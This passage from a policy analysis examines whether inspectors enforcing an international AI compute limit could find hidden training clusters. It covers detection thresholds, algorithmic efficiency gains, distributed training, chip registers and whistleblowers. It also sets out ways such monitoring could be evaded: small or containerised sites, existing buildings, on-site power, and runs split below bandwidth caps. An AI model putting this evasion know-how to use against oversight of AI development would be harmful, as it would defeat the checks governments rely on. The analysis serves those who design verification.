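The 15 per cent is also out of date. It matches the share in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites when the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents. Cottier put the share at 26 per cent for March 2026, and Epoch AI estimated 45 per cent for 6 November, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. A small research team has therefore located a much larger share from public sources since the hub began. The team looks mainly for large datacentres that opened in 2024 or later, most of them American, so the chips it has not located aren't necessarily hidden.

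The ownership figure is less certain than "traced" implies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its estimates mainly on chip companies' revenue and on reports about who bought what. These estimates can show how much computing power Microsoft owns, but not which building it is in. They also leave smuggled chips out of China's total, so some of those chips are presumably counted under other owners.

A million is therefore not a safe upper limit. A hidden cluster could also contain chips from the 15.7 million with a known owner. Ten thousand H100s are less than 0.1 per cent of that total, and a large owner could lose or divert that many without visibly changing Epoch AI's estimates.

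### What a satellite can see

Analysts recognise a datacentre in satellite images by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful sign, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a tower beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

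Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 megawatts as the size below which satellite detection may fail. The figure comes from one image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very little evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten say the result shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, not that it is impossible at five, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods.

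The figure could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI warns that its search may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. It adds that Amazon's standard datacentres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips.

Electricity records can help when images don't, because AI chips draw power steadily day and night. But smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too, and US officials have identified 137 such mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A state could also generate the power on site, leaving no utility record. Inspectors might detect an underground site from the vibrations of its cooling equipment, but they would already have to suspect the site to put sensors nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is actively hiding it.

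More efficient chips increase the computing power that a hidden site can hold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese datacentre with 170 megawatts of power for about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. By Epoch AI's figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 0.85 kilowatts for each. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents with Horinger's chips and 11,800 with Colossus 2's. A satellite search that missed sites of this size would miss more computing power in the country with the more efficient chips.

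### From 10,000 chips to 46

Better algorithms shrink the site further. Suppose training a model with a certain ability now takes 10,000 H100s running for a month. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year, a month of training will take about 3,300 chips after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will take about 46 chips after three years, which would fit in half a shipping container.

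Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate as an estimate. The sixfold rate only illustrates how much depends on the assumption, since doubling the annual rate makes the site one-eighth as large after three years. Researchers infer such rates by comparing models from different years, but those models also differ in their data and in the tests used to judge them. Progress may also be faster for some skills than for others. A ban on research could slow it, and AI systems that do research could speed it up. Koopmanschap and Barten don't commit to any rate.

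These calculations are about reproducing an ability that some model already has. A later developer knows that the goal is achievable, can read published research, and may be able to train on an earlier model's answers. Developers trying to surpass every existing model lack these advantages for the new part of the work, and so far they have usually needed more computing power each time. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

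While that race continues, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s is a poor way to get ahead, because it has less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity and better algorithms also help the owner of Colossus 2.

An agreement that stopped the race would change this, because the largest permitted runs would no longer grow. If a secret team improved its algorithms threefold each year, it would take about 4.3 years before its 10,000 chips could match what Colossus 2 can train today in a run of the same length. At the sixfold rate, it would take 2.6 years. These estimates are probably too short, because the secret team would have few chips for experiments and no help from the rest of the field. Still, inspectors enforcing a freeze would probably need to find smaller and smaller sites the longer it lasted.

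### Lowering the limit

Governments could respond by lowering the legal limit each year, and under the MIRI draft they would eventually have to. If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take less than the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after a little over two years. Inspectors could then no longer forbid the run because of its size alone.

A lower limit covers many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 datacentres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these would be doing ordinary work, but their owners would still have to accept inspections or prove that they had no AI chips. A low enough limit would also cover ordinary graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave those out of their analysis, so even their pessimistic conclusion assumes that dangerous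 work requires specialised chips.

### Training across several sites

A developer can also divide a large training run across several small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. INTELLECT-1 showed that this can work over ordinary internet connections, though such runs are usually less efficient and harder to manage.

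Ordinary companies also have a reason to develop these methods. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* suggests that developers may spread leading models over distant sites because it is hard to deliver enough electricity to one place. The methods could then improve even if nobody intended to evade an agreement.

One hundred sites with 100 chips each are far harder for inspectors to recognise than one site with 10,000, but something can go wrong at any of them. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery in a year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that inspectors found at least one. Finding one would let them seize only 1 per cent of the chips, however, and the owner might say that the chips were for something else. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* raises the same problem of deniability and explains that the draft agreement therefore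 also limits the connections of unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any home connection but slower than the links between AI chips. Inspectors can check this limit at a small site without proving what the site was for. The limit would not stop training methods that need little communication.

### Starting the register early

Existing chips matter most if an agreement begins late. A register that starts at the factory covers new chips from the first day, but owners have to declare the old ones, and a dishonest owner can leave some out. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to find the undeclared old chips only once, since hidden sites could not get any more.

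*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that capacity is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1, so the amount of hidden hardware could grow quickly too. If a million of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for and that share stays the same, the number will be nearly 11 million in two years. Because of this rapid growth, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls for international tracking to begin soon, before governments have agreed what to do with the information. It finds no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors.

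Growth also makes old chips a smaller part of the total. With the stock growing 3.3 times a year, chips sold more than two years ago make up about 9 per cent of it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the H100 had fallen below 10 per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. This supports Belfield's view that old chips matter little in an open race.

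Most of the chips would keep working, though. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, a stock of 10,000 chips would lose only about 220 in five years. Old chips use more electricity for the same work and are harder to repair without a supplier, but if better algorithms reduce the number needed threefold each year, an ageing stock would still gain ability much faster than it lost it. Waiting for old chips to wear out would therefore do little to enforce a permanent limit on ability.

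### People who might reveal a site

Secret projects need staff, who may talk. If each of 100 employees had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 per cent. With ten employees, it would be about 10 per cent. Smaller sites are therefore harder to discover this way too. These figures are only illustrative, and a state that punished informers' families could make them much lower.

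Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research. An intelligence agency could notice if several of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. The MIRI draft would combine such information with shipping records, electricity data and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another state's request.

Barnett and colleagues rate espionage and whistleblower programmes as technologically ready, but the rating doesn't measure how often they would succeed. Governments publish little about their intelligence methods, so outsiders can't work out the smallest site an agency would find.

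### Whether inspectors would be in time

Inspectors have a long time to notice a new datacentre. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites in Epoch AI's database go from construction to operation in just over a year to about 3.6 years. Satellite images can show cleared land and new roofs well before the chips arrive. But a state that put chips in an existing factory would avoid most of this visible construction, and a containerised datacentre can arrive with its cooling already installed.

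The training run may be much shorter than the table shows. The table gives the time for H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers could cut that time by about half.

| H100s at the hidden site | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
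| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

The sites that are hardest to see also take the longest to train a model, which gives inspectors more time to find them. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a particular site in any month. If the owner spends 18 months building the site and one month training, inspectors have a 62 per cent chance of finding it before the run ends. If the owner uses an existing building and starts training at once, the chance is only 5 per cent. If that building has fewer chips and the run takes ten months, the chance rises to 40 per cent.

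How easily inspectors could catch a hidden training run depends heavily on the legal limit. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months, and the site would probably be noticed in satellite images unless the owner worked very hard to hide it. A run just above the MIRI draft's limit would take 10,000 H100s about three days. Inspectors could hardly detect, investigate and stop it in that time, so they would have to find the chips before the run began.
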